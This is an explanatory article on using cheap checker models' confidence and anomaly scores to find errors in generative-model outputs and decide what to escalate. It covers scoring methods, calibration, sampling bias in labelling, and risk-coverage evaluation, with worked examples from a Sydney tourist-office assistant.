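# Classifier confidence as a guide to errors in generative model outputs, and when to pay for closer verification

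## What is being checked, and what does a confidence score claim?

A generative model produces new material, such as an answer, a summary, a piece of code, or the amino-acid sequence of a new protein. Some of its outputs are wrong, and these often look just like the right ones. Checking every output carefully takes time and money, so a common compromise is to have a second, much cheaper model score every output and to carefully check only those that look doubtful.

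The generator is the model that produces the outputs, and the checker is the cheap model that scores them. The checker may be a small classifier trained for the task, a probe (a very small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity) or a language model prompted to act as a judge. For each output, the checker returns a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the output, or the checker's verdict on it, is correct. Some systems instead use an anomaly score, which measures how much an input or output differs from a reference set, though an unusual output can still be correct. The system accepts outputs that score at or above a threshold and escalates the rest, meaning it sends them to a more expensive check, which may be a stronger model, a test run, a person or, in protein design, a laboratory experiment.

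A tourist office in Sydney, for example, might use a language model to answer visitors' questions from the office's own leaflets. One leaflet contains only two facts, that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932 and that visitors can walk across it on the eastern side. When a visitor asks about the bridge, the model writes a few sentences, and the checker compares each one with the leaflet and scores it. Sentences with high scores go straight to the visitor, and a member of staff checks the rest.

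The idea predates generative models. C. K. Chow, an IBM engineer working on machines that recognise printed characters, gave it a classic treatment in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine could decline to name a character and pass it on for a rescan or manual inspection. If the designer knows the probabilities, the best rule is to reject a character whenever the probability of its likeliest reading falls below a fixed threshold, which depends on the penalties for errors and rejections. Chow noted that the machine would have read some of the rejected characters correctly. In computer vision, Viola and Jones (2001) used a related method to save computation in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*. Their face detector ran a chain of 38 classifiers over every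 small region of an image. The designers could tune a first stage, which needed only about 60 processor instructions, to keep all the faces in a validation set while letting through 40% of the regions without one. Later stages did more work on the remaining regions, and on a difficult test set the detector computed an average of 10 features per region out of more than 6,000. This type of cascade does more work on promising regions rather than doubtful ones, however, and doesn't re-examine any region that the first stage discards. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) returned to Chow's problem in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopting the name "selective classification" and studying how far a classifier can lower its error rate by answering fewer cases.

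### Wrong by which standard?

Counting errors requires a reference standard, meaning whatever settles whether an output is right. For code it may be a set of tests, and for a designed protein a laboratory measurement. For the tourist office it is the leaflet, which causes a problem if the assistant writes that the bridge opened in 1932 and that the Middlesbrough firm Dorman Long built it. Both statements are true, but the leaflet doesn't mention the builder.

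*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines this mismatch exactly. Under what it calls reference faithfulness, an answer is in error if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under factual correctness, an answer is in error if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference, or a specific claim (a name, date or number) that is false. The two standards agree on most simple cases. "It opened in 1932" passes both, and "It opened in 1923" fails both. "It opened in 1932, and a Canadian firm built it" also fails both, because a correct main answer does not excuse a false detail. The standards differ on the sentence about Dorman Long, which is an error under reference faithfulness but correct under factual correctness.

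Conversely, an answer can be faithful to its source but wrong because the source is mistaken. This would happen if the leaflet misprinted the opening year as 1923 and an assistant repeated it.

The right standard depends on the use. Valjakka and colleagues accept that faithfulness is often the proper target when answers have to rest on supplied documents, as in summarising or answering from retrieved text. The tourist office may well want it, because staff can vouch for a leaflet but not for what a language model adds from its training. A checker does harm when it applies one standard and the people relying on it have the other in mind. Valjakka and colleagues tested this on 900 question-and-answer pairs, with human labels for factual correctness and seven language models as judges. For most pairings of judge and generator, the judge agreed better with the human labels when it was told to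 assess factual correctness rather than faithfulness. The effect did not consistently shrink with more capable judges.

Faithfulness itself can be read more strictly or more loosely. *FaithLens* (2025), a study of how to detect unsupported statements, prompts its baseline models to accept a statement if the document strongly implies it, even without stating it outright. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of human faithfulness judgements, requires the source to directly support or trivially entail every factual claim, and it counts any doubt against the sentence. Suppose the assistant tells a visitor that crossing the bridge on foot is free, when the leaflet invites people to walk across and mentions no ticket. A judge could reasonably pass that sentence under the looser wording but should fail it under the stricter one.

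Studies also differ in how much text they judge at once. The human labels of Valjakka and colleagues apply to whole answers, while the *Averaging Bias* prompt covers one sentence at a time. A ten-sentence answer with one bad sentence counts as a wrong answer under the first method and as one error in ten sentences under the second, so error rates from the two kinds of study can't be compared without adjustment.

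### Doubt about the output and doubt about the verdict

A confidence score can indicate how likely an output is to be wrong, or how likely the checker's verdict on that output is to be wrong. People use the word "confidence" for both, though one can be high when the other is low.

Say the checker estimates, for each sentence, the probability that the leaflet supports it, and returns the verdict "supported" when that probability is at least one half. Confidence in the output is the probability itself. Confidence in the verdict is the probability of whichever verdict the checker gave. With invented but plausible numbers:

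| Sentence from the assistant | Verdict | Confidence in the output | Confidence in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | supported | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Walking across is free. | supported | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| The bridge opened in 1923. | unsupported | 0.03 | 0.97 |

In the last row, the checker's verdict that the sentence is bad is near-certain. Low confidence in the output means that the sentence is probably wrong, whereas low confidence in the verdict means that the checker cannot determine whether it is. A threshold of 0.8 on confidence in the output sends both the free crossing and the wrong year to a member of staff, but the same threshold on confidence in the verdict sends only the free crossing.

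Which number to use depends on what the system does with a sentence the checker rejects. If it can delete the sentence or have the generator rewrite it, nobody needs to review the wrong year, and staff should spend their time on sentences where confidence in the verdict is low. If the system can only accept or escalate, the wrong year must be escalated too, and sentences should be sorted by confidence in the output. It is a bad mistake to treat confidence in the verdict as confidence in the output, because a sentence judged wrong with 0.97 confidence would then go straight to the visitor.

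A small instance of the other confusion sits in the *Averaging Bias* prompt. Its instructions for a sentence that is pure connective tissue, such as "In summary," are to label it faithful with low confidence. There is nothing in such a sentence to be wrong. A system that read low confidence as a sign of error would send it to a person all the same. (The prompt's output format has room only for a 0 or a 1, so any confidence would have to come from somewhere else, such as the probability that the model gave to that digit.)

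In a chain of ordinary classifiers, a label is both the output and the verdict, so doubt about one is doubt about the other. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study chains in which one model labels an input and passes it to a model that uses more compute when confidence in the label is too low. The label also served as both output and verdict in Chow's character reader. The two are separate only when one model writes and another judges, and much of the vocabulary dates from before that was common.

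The checker's verdicts warrant doubt. In experiments by Valjakka and colleagues, every automatic labelling method agreed with the human annotator substantially less than a second human did.

### Counting what the checker catches

Suppose the Sydney assistant writes 1,000 sentences and 100 of them are wrong by the office's chosen standard. The base error rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong before any checking, is 10%. The checker scores the sentences, and the office escalates the 200 with the lowest scores. Of those 200, 70 are wrong.

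The escalation rate, the share of outputs sent to the more expensive check, is then 20%. Coverage, the share accepted without escalation, is 80%. The catch rate, the share of all errors that are escalated, is 70 out of 100, or 70%. The 800 accepted sentences still contain 30 errors, a rate of 3.75%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this last figure, the error rate among the answers a system keeps, selective risk. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk, and it reduces coverage unless no scores lie between the old and new thresholds.

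One way to judge a catch rate of 70% is to compare it with a random-escalation control, which escalates the same number of outputs but chooses them at random. Two hundred sentences drawn at random would contain 20 of the 100 errors on average, compared with the 70 the checker caught, so its scores do help find errors here. If the checker had escalated 70% of all the sentences to catch 70% of the errors, it would have done no better than random selection.

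The base error rate depends on both the generator and the task. Valjakka and colleagues built their sample to compare labelling methods, not to estimate how often models err. In it, three small open models gave wrong answers between 38% and 51% of the time. The rate varied more across question sets, from about 30% on general trivia to 72% on questions that require combining several facts. The base rate also affects what share of the sentences a checker flags are wrong. In the Sydney example, the checker flagged 70% of the wrong sentences and about 14% of the right ones, so roughly one flagged sentence in three was wrong. Suppose those two percentages stayed the same but the assistant improved until only 10 sentences in 1,000 were wrong. The checker would then flag about 150 sentences, of which only 7 would be errors, so staff would read about twenty correct sentences for each wrong one.

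### Ranking and calibration

All these rates depend on the threshold, but error AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the scores without choosing one. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong sentences score 0.3 and 0.7, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The wrong sentence scores lower in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the error AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every wrong output scores below every right one.

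Calibration is a different property, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If scores are calibrated, 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 should be correct, but the scores can still be useless for finding errors.

A checker that returns 0.9 for every sentence the Sydney assistant writes is perfectly calibrated if nine in ten of those sentences are right. But its error AUROC is 0.5, and no threshold can separate the right sentences from the wrong ones. Another checker might give every right sentence 0.99 and every wrong sentence 0.95. Its ranking is perfect, and escalating the sentences that score below 0.97 would catch every error and nothing else. However, its scores are badly calibrated, because none of the sentences that score 0.95 are right.

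Luo and colleagues point out that calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for good selection, which requires only that right answers rank ahead of wrong ones. They note that calibration is still convenient, because if the scores are perfectly calibrated, accepting only outputs scored 0.8 or above keeps the error rate among them to no more than 20%. The constant checker stays within that limit without catching any errors, since it scores every output 0.9 and so accepts them all, including the 10% that are wrong.

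An operator using the checker with perfect ranking needs a sample of outputs whose correctness is already known to find the useful threshold of 0.97. An operator who took the scores at face value and set the threshold at 0.8 would accept every error. Calibration also matters when weighing the cost of checking. The break-even error probability is the chance of error above which checking an output saves more than it costs, and an operator can compare a score with it only if the score is calibrated.

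## Where do confidence and anomaly scores come from?

Some scores come from the generator's own calculations, some from the text it produces, and others from a second model or a comparison with earlier data. Which scores an operator can use depends largely on their access to the generator. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), a benchmark of 16 methods for detecting false output from language models, sorts the methods into three groups. Black-box methods need only the generator's text, which any customer of a commercial model gets. Grey-box methods also need the generator's probabilities for each word. White-box methods need the numbers inside the network, which usually means having a copy of the model.

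### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. The generator has already computed these numbers, so this score needs no extra model call.

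The product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a five-token answer scores 0.77 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.36, though the model was equally sure of each token. The usual remedy is to average the logarithms. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, use this length-normalised score for an answer of n tokens:

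mean log-probability = (1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt and tᵢ is the i-th token of the answer. The exponential of the mean is a typical probability per token, which is 0.95 for both answers. Perplexity, a common alternative, is one divided by that probability, so high perplexity means low confidence.

Averaging can hide a single bad token. Suppose the Sydney assistant writes a twenty-token sentence in which the wrong year had a probability of 0.10 and the other nineteen tokens had 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.88, which is higher than that of a correct sentence whose tokens all had 0.85. Scoring each sentence by its least likely token would catch the wrong year, but it would also give a low score to any sentence with an unusual choice of word.

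Token probabilities mix doubt about facts with doubt about wording. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, give the example of an opinion question on which a model spread its probability over many phrasings, though its answers all took the same position. It is more dangerous when a model has firmly learned a false fact, because it then gives the false token a high probability and the score doesn't flag the error. Greedy decoding always chooses the token with the highest probability, and Kumaran and colleagues argue that a system with only this signal has no basis for concluding that it made a mistake.

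Some providers also withhold token probabilities. Do Rosario and Atef (2026) requested them from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, a study of models that check claims against documents, but the API rejected the request.

If token probabilities are available, an operator can make one short extra call that asks the generator to label its own answer true or false, then use the probability of the "false" token as the score. This avoids most of the problems with length and wording, but the judgement still comes from the model that gave the answer.

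### Confidence stated in words

The operator can also ask the generator to state its confidence. Kumaran and colleagues had their models follow each answer with one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares generative judges with a newer type of checker, instead prompts the judge to give every permitted label a probability, and the probabilities must sum to 1. Either approach works through any text interface and adds only a few tokens to the answer.

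The confidence a model states is itself generated text, and nothing in the procedure ties it to how often the model is right. Stated confidences and the probabilities a model computes over its labels estimate different things, according to do Rosario and Atef, who therefore refuse to list them side by side. Li, Fang and colleagues found that the usefulness of stated confidence varied strongly between tasks and models.

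A model's stated confidence can predict its errors nearly as well as token probabilities do. When Kumaran and colleagues put 7,227 trivia questions to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, stated confidence had an error AUROC of 0.74, against 0.76 for token probabilities. Stated confidence was also somewhat better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and observed accuracy) of 0.13, against 0.20 for token probabilities.

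A ten-phrase scale produces many ties. If the model marks 900 of its 1,000 sentences "almost certain", no threshold can separate the worst hundred of those from the rest. The model also uses the same knowledge to answer and to state its confidence, so it may well give the top rating to a falsehood it has learned firmly.

### Disagreement among repeated samples

A model's guesses often change from one sample to the next, so sampling methods generate several answers to the same question, using random rather than greedy decoding, and measure how much the answers differ. The simplest methods compare the answers' wording. SelfCheckGPT, one of the methods in *OpenHalDet*, tests whether the extra samples support or contradict the main answer.

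Semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning. It first groups samples that mean the same thing, so that a change of phrasing doesn't count as disagreement. A common rule, as Liang and colleagues describe it, groups two answers together if each entails the other, so "10 cents" and "$0.10" count as the same answer. It then computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

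Suppose the operator asks the assistant ten times when the Harbour Bridge opened, without giving it the leaflet. Seven answers mean 1932, two mean 1923 and one means 1930. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is:

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80

Ten different answers would give the maximum entropy, ln 10, or about 2.30. This version counts samples, so it needs only their text. Other versions weight each group by the probabilities of its answers. Li, Fang and colleagues class semantic entropy as a grey-box method.

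If all ten answers say 1923, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. This is the lowest possible uncertainty even though every answer is wrong, because sampling can reveal only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Liang and colleagues show a case of this in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model whose sampled answers to a maths question agreed on a wrong result.

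Another limitation of the formula is that it uses only the sizes of the groups, not which group is right. If seven answers had been 1923 and two had been 1932, the entropy would still be 0.80. The entropy is also the same whichever of the ten answers the visitor receives, so it measures doubt about the question rather than about a particular answer. An operator who wants to score the answer itself can use the share of samples that agree with it, which here would be 0.7, 0.2 or 0.1.

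Sampling is also expensive, which makes it less useful as a way to save money. Drawing ten samples takes ten more calls to the generator. Testing all 45 pairs of answers for entailment in both directions takes another 90 small checks, though comparing each answer with one member of each group takes fewer. Li, Fang and colleagues found that gathering the evidence often accounts for most of a detection method's cost.

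### Probes on hidden states

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the network updates. In Gemma 3 27B the list has 5,376 numbers and passes through 62 layers. A probe takes the list at one layer and one position and turns it into a probability. It is usually a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

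Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The developer fits w and b to a set of labelled examples. The probe then takes almost no extra compute to run, because the generator has already computed h. It requires white-box access, so only their owners can use it on most commercial models.

There is a good theoretical reason to measure uncertainty inside the model. The final hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the generated tokens determine the meaning of an answer. Liang and colleagues therefore rank hidden states as carrying the most information, followed by token probabilities and then meanings. However, a probe still has to find the relevant information. Li, Fang and colleagues found that fuller access to a model raises the best performance a method can reach but doesn't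 guarantee a dependable gain.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's hidden states contain a judgement that the model doesn't put into words. Gemma first answered each trivia question and stated its confidence. It then received the question and its own answer in a new prompt and had to output Y or N for whether the answer was correct. Finally, it could answer again. The researchers probed the hidden state at the line break just after the answer in the second prompt. The instruction to verify came later in the prompt, so it couldn't affect that hidden state.

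The probe predicted the coming Y or N with an AUROC of 0.986. The best combination of signals from outside the network, including token probabilities and stated confidence, reached 0.908. The difference was larger among wrong answers alone, where the probe scored 0.958 and the combination 0.715. On those answers, token probabilities alone did no better than chance, but stated confidence was somewhat informative.

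These numbers measure how well the probe predicts the model's verdict on its own answer, and that verdict was often wrong. Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. A checker that predicted those verdicts perfectly and escalated every expected N would catch only 32% of the wrong answers. A developer who wants to catch errors should train the probe on whether answers are correct. Azaria and Mitchell did roughly this in 2023, when they trained classifiers on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Kumaran and colleagues put the accuracy of that approach at 60–80%.

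In the study's last step, Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers when given the chance, and about a third of the changes produced a correct answer. The probe weakly predicted which changes would do so, with an AUROC of 0.614, while the outside signals did no better than guessing. This suggests that probes might help decide whether to return a rejected answer to the generator or send it straight to a person.

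The model also appears to use the information at the line break. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with averaged values, Gemma almost lost its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break, in one middle layer, recovered about 74% of that ability. Erasing the line break's state alone had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

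A probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. If they all come from trivia questions, the probe's weights may not suit summaries or code, so the developer has to test the probe on each new task. Even on familiar tasks, a probe may be poor at detecting a false fact that the generator learned in the same way as true ones.

### Verifiers, judges and decision models

A separate model can score the generator's finished output, using the source document if there is one. This takes one extra model call and works with any generator.

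A trained verifier is a model trained on human-labelled examples, such as claims paired with documents that do or don't support them. It returns the probability that a document supports a claim. These models can be small, and Do Rosario and Atef credit earlier work on one, MiniCheck, with showing that specialised checkers can approach the performance of much larger judges. A language-model judge needs instructions rather than training. Its confidence score is either the probability of its verdict token or a figure in its output, so the score has the limitations of whichever method the operator uses. Judges also have biases, including towards longer answers and text they generated themselves.

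A third option, the decision model, appeared in 2026. The user supplies some text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and the model returns its chosen answer and a probability for every answer on the list, without any prose. One such model is Jev, from the company TypeSafe, which says that it trained Jev specifically for calibrated decisions and that Jev is free from hallucinations. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) explain that "free from hallucinations" means only that Jev's output always fits the required format. The main attraction is the low price. Do Rosario and Atef put the cost of checking a thousand claims at about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra.

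A probability is "native", in do Rosario and Atef's terms, when the model returns it directly over the permitted answers, as Jev does. Native probabilities are convenient but still need testing. Freyer and colleagues had 13 decision models answer 1,273 medical exam questions themselves, rather than check another model's answers. Among answers given a probability of at least 0.90, Jev and a competitor, Solar Decide, both had an average probability of about 0.98, but 98% of Jev's answers were correct and only 89% of Solar Decide's.

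The number can also change between runs. Across three runs, Jev gave its chosen answer exactly the same probability on only 45% of the questions. The changes averaged only about 0.015, but Freyer and colleagues point out that an answer that scores 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another would fall on different sides of a 0.90 threshold.

All of these checkers are limited by what they receive. A verifier that works from a leaflet with a misprinted year should pass a sentence that repeats the misprint. A checker that scores one sentence at a time can't flag an answer that omits today's walkway closure, because no sentence contains the mistake. A judge without a document has to rely on its own knowledge, which may contain the same errors as the generator's.

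### Anomaly scores

For an anomaly score, the reference set is typically the generator's training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, built such scores for models that summarise and translate. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a text to get a single list of numbers, z. They did the same for thousands of training examples and computed the mean of those lists, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance:

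MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

If each text were described by a single number, this score would be the square of how many standard deviations that number is from the mean, so a text three standard deviations away would score 9. If the training examples follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, a text with a large distance lies in a region of low density, where there are few training examples. The method needs hidden states and a reference set but no extra calls to the generator.

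A text can be far from the training data simply because it is odd by any standard. Ren and colleagues therefore also computed its distance to a broad background collection, such as general web text, and subtracted it. A text at distance 9 from the training data and 4 from the background gets a relative distance of 5, which marks it as unfamiliar. If the distances are 9 and 20, the text gets −11 and counts as familiar.

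This worked well for detecting unfamiliar articles. The researchers trained a summarising model on BBC news articles, then gave it articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The relative distance of the summaries distinguished these articles from BBC ones with an AUROC of 0.958. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424, which is worse than chance, because the model tended to be more confident on the unfamiliar articles.

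### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Such a score may not help to find errors, because it can flag accurate outputs and pass false ones. Suppose a visitor asks the Sydney assistant to describe the bridge in a limerick. Even if the limerick is accurate, the system will flag it because it is far from the ordinary prose in the reference set. But the system will probably pass "The bridge opened in 1923", a typical sentence that differs from the true one only in the order of two digits. Flagging good outputs because they are unusual could be an especially serious problem in protein design, where the aim is often to make something new.

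Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these methods are unreliable even at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They studied image classifiers, which learn features only to separate the classes in their training data. In one experiment they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier's own uncertainty doesn't reliably identify unfamiliar images either, because it can be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous image and confident about an unfamiliar one.

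Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not be a detector of errors. Li, Lu and colleagues note that some changes in the data, such as a move from handwritten to typed characters, leave the correct label unchanged. A model may handle such a change well. An operator who uses distance as a sign of error has to assume both that distant features indicate unfamiliar material and that the generator makes more mistakes on such material.

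The second assumption is often reasonable, and it is the best argument for anomaly scores. Suppose 100 of the assistant's 1,000 sentences are wrong and 200 concern unfamiliar topics. If 30% of the unfamiliar sentences and 5% of the others are wrong, escalating the unfamiliar ones catches 60 of the 100 errors. If the error rate is 10% in both groups, it catches 20, the same as escalating 200 sentences at random. The anomaly score identifies unfamiliar topics equally well in both cases, but using it to choose sentences beats random selection only if the generator makes mistakes more often on those topics.

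Ren and colleagues found both situations in their summaries, which human raters scored from 1 to 5. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well each score ranked the summaries by quality, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. On BBC articles alone, the relative distance of the output had a tau of only 0.053, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. When they mixed in other news, Reddit stories and dialogues, the tau for relative distance rose to 0.385, compared with 0.300 for perplexity. Distance should catch some of the mistakes on the new material, such as the summary "All images are copyrighted", which the model often produced for CNN articles.

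The advantage did not extend to translation, where quality was measured automatically instead of by human ratings. On a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar texts, relative distance correlated with quality at a tau of at most 0.195, compared with 0.286 for perplexity. On the mixed data for both tasks, adding a text's rank on perplexity to its rank on relative distance predicted quality better than either score alone.

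## How do you test whether a score tracks real errors?

You can test whether a score tracks real errors by having someone establish which outputs in a sample are wrong, then checking whether those outputs scored lower than the correct ones. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes in the test come from choosing the wrong outputs to label or labelling them badly.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

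The sample should be drawn at random from the outputs the system produces in its intended use. For the tourist office, that means sentences written in reply to real visitors, with each topic appearing as often as visitors ask about it. Answers to public trivia questions would have a different base error rate and probably different kinds of error.

The office has to choose the reference standard and the unit of text before labelling starts. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested scores on long answers claim by claim and sentence by sentence. For claims, the best score had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80, depending on the model and question set. Values for sentences from the same data were consistently lower, and none exceeded 0.716. An office that plans to escalate sentences should therefore test its checker on sentences.

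The people who label the outputs shouldn't see the scores, because a high score such as 0.97 can lead them to check less carefully. A second person should label part of the sample independently, to show how ambiguous the standard is. Valjakka and colleagues did this for 300 of their 900 answers and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026), a study of how labelling errors distort these tests, reports a kappa of 0.88 on one model's answers to trivia questions but 0.75 on its answers to ambiguous ones.

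The office can then compare scores with labels and compute an interval for each result. If it also uses the sample to choose a threshold, it needs fresh data to test that threshold.

Suppose the sample is ten sentences, which is far too few for a real test but easy to work through by hand. The three wrong sentences have confidence 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and the seven right ones have 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98. Each row of the table adds one more accepted sentence, from highest confidence to lowest.

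| Sentences accepted | Confidence of the latest | Label of the latest | Errors accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.92 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | wrong | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.85 | right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.70 | right | 1 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.50 | right | 2 | 0.22 |
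| 10 | 0.40 | wrong | 3 | 0.30 |

Escalating the three lowest-scoring sentences catches two of the three errors, whereas three sentences chosen at random would contain 0.9 errors on average. One of the seven accepted sentences is still wrong.

### Labels from the flagged outputs alone

If staff tested the score using only the three escalated sentences, which they will read anyway, they would find two errors and one false alarm but have no reason to suspect the sentence at 0.90.

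*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) works out what partial labels like these can establish. The assistant's accuracy would be 10% if the seven unread sentences were all wrong and 80% if they were all right. The catch rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 100%. Reading more flagged sentences wouldn't narrow these ranges, because all the uncertainty is in the sentences that passed. Statisticians call this verification bias, and they studied it in medical tests long before language models existed.

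The remedy is to label a random sample of the accepted outputs too, and to weight those labels so they represent all the accepted outputs. Suppose the same pattern holds across 1,000 sentences. Staff check the 300 escalated ones and find 200 errors, then check a random 70 of the 700 accepted ones and find 10. Pooling these labels without weights would give an error rate of 57% (210 of 370). But each of the 70 represents ten accepted sentences, so the best estimate is 100 errors among the accepted sentences and 300 overall. That gives an estimated error rate of 30% and a catch rate of 67%. An AUROC computed from these labels needs the same weights.

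More generally, an auditor can sort outputs into confidence bands, label a random sample from each, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all outputs:

estimated accuracy = Σ (share of outputs in band j) × (accuracy of the sample from band j)

Estimating accuracy by labeling a sample from each confidence band works even if the scores are badly calibrated, because the scores only decide which band an output falls in. Choi and colleagues simulated this on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of labels, and 2.46 when larger bands got more. Most answers were in the high-confidence bands, so dividing the labels equally put too many in bands that hardly affected overall accuracy.

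### Measuring the ranking

With n₀ wrong outputs and n₁ right ones, the error AUROC is:

error AUROC = (number of wrong–right pairs in which the wrong output scores lower + ½ × number of ties) / (n₀ × n₁)

In the example, the wrong sentence at 0.40 scores below all seven right ones, the one at 0.60 below six, and the one at 0.90 below three. The wrong sentence therefore scores lower in 16 of the 21 pairs, a fraction of 0.76.

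The error AUROC helps choose between checkers for the same generator before anyone has settled on a threshold. It can mislead once the office knows how many sentences it can escalate. Suppose a second checker ranks the three errors second, fourth and fifth from the bottom. Like the first checker, it gets 16 of the 21 pairs right. If staff can read three sentences, they catch only one error with the second checker, compared with two with the first. If they can read five, they catch all three with the second and still only two with the first. An office that can read a fixed number of sentences should compare the checkers' catch rates at that number.

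### Measuring the probabilities

The quickest test of calibration is to compare mean confidence with accuracy. In the example these are 0.76 and 0.70, so the checker is overconfident by six points on average. That average can hide large errors in opposite directions, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups the outputs into bins by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

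Here N is the number of outputs and n_b is the number in bin b. ECE depends heavily on the choice of bins. For the ten sentences, it is 0.06 with one bin, 0.16 with five equal bins and 0.29 with ten (counting a score on a boundary in the lower bin). When most bins hold only one or two sentences, much of the ECE is noise.

Wide bins can also hide serious miscalibration in a large sample. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) examined an image classifier whose confidence was off by only about two points across the bin from 0.9 to 1. Yet accuracy was just 50% for images with confidence between 0.90 and 0.91. The bin's overall error was small because most of its images scored above 0.98, where calibration was good. An operator who plans to escalate everything below 0.91 would need to know the accuracy in that narrow band, which the ECE does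 not show.

The Brier score avoids bins by taking the squared gap between each confidence and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here sᵢ is the confidence and cᵢ is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. The Brier score for the ten sentences is 0.174, and lower is better. A checker that gave every sentence 0.70 would score 0.21. The wrong sentence at 0.90 accounts for almost half of the total, because the penalty is the square of the gap between sᵢ and cᵢ. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the confidences separate right outputs from wrong ones, so an operator can't tell from it which of the two needs work. Ding and colleagues reject it as a main measure of calibration for that reason.

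If the score will be used as a probability, the Brier score is suited to comparing two checkers on the same outputs. Expected calibration error (ECE) helps determine whether a checker's scores need correcting first, though calibration matters most near the break-even error probability.

### Risk and coverage

Plotting the last column of the table against the share of sentences accepted gives the risk-coverage curve. This curve is the most relevant to the office's decision, because coverage determines how much staff have to read and selective risk is the error rate visitors see. The formula in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) allows penalties other than a simple error count, so the office could penalise a wrong closing time more than a misspelt name.

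The curve doesn't always fall as the system accepts fewer sentences. In the example, the risk is 0.14 when the system accepts seven sentences and 0.25 when it accepts only four, because both sets include the one confident error.

The area under the curve averages the risk over every level of coverage. Luo and colleagues compute it as:

area = (1/N) × Σ (errors among the i most confident outputs) / i, for i from 1 to N

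The area for the ten sentences is 0.153. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes that a random order has an expected risk equal to the overall error rate at every coverage, so its expected area here would be 0.30. Even a perfect ranking would score 0.065, because accepting eight or more sentences means accepting at least one error. Subtracting this minimum from 0.153 gives the excess area, 0.088, the part a better ranking could remove.

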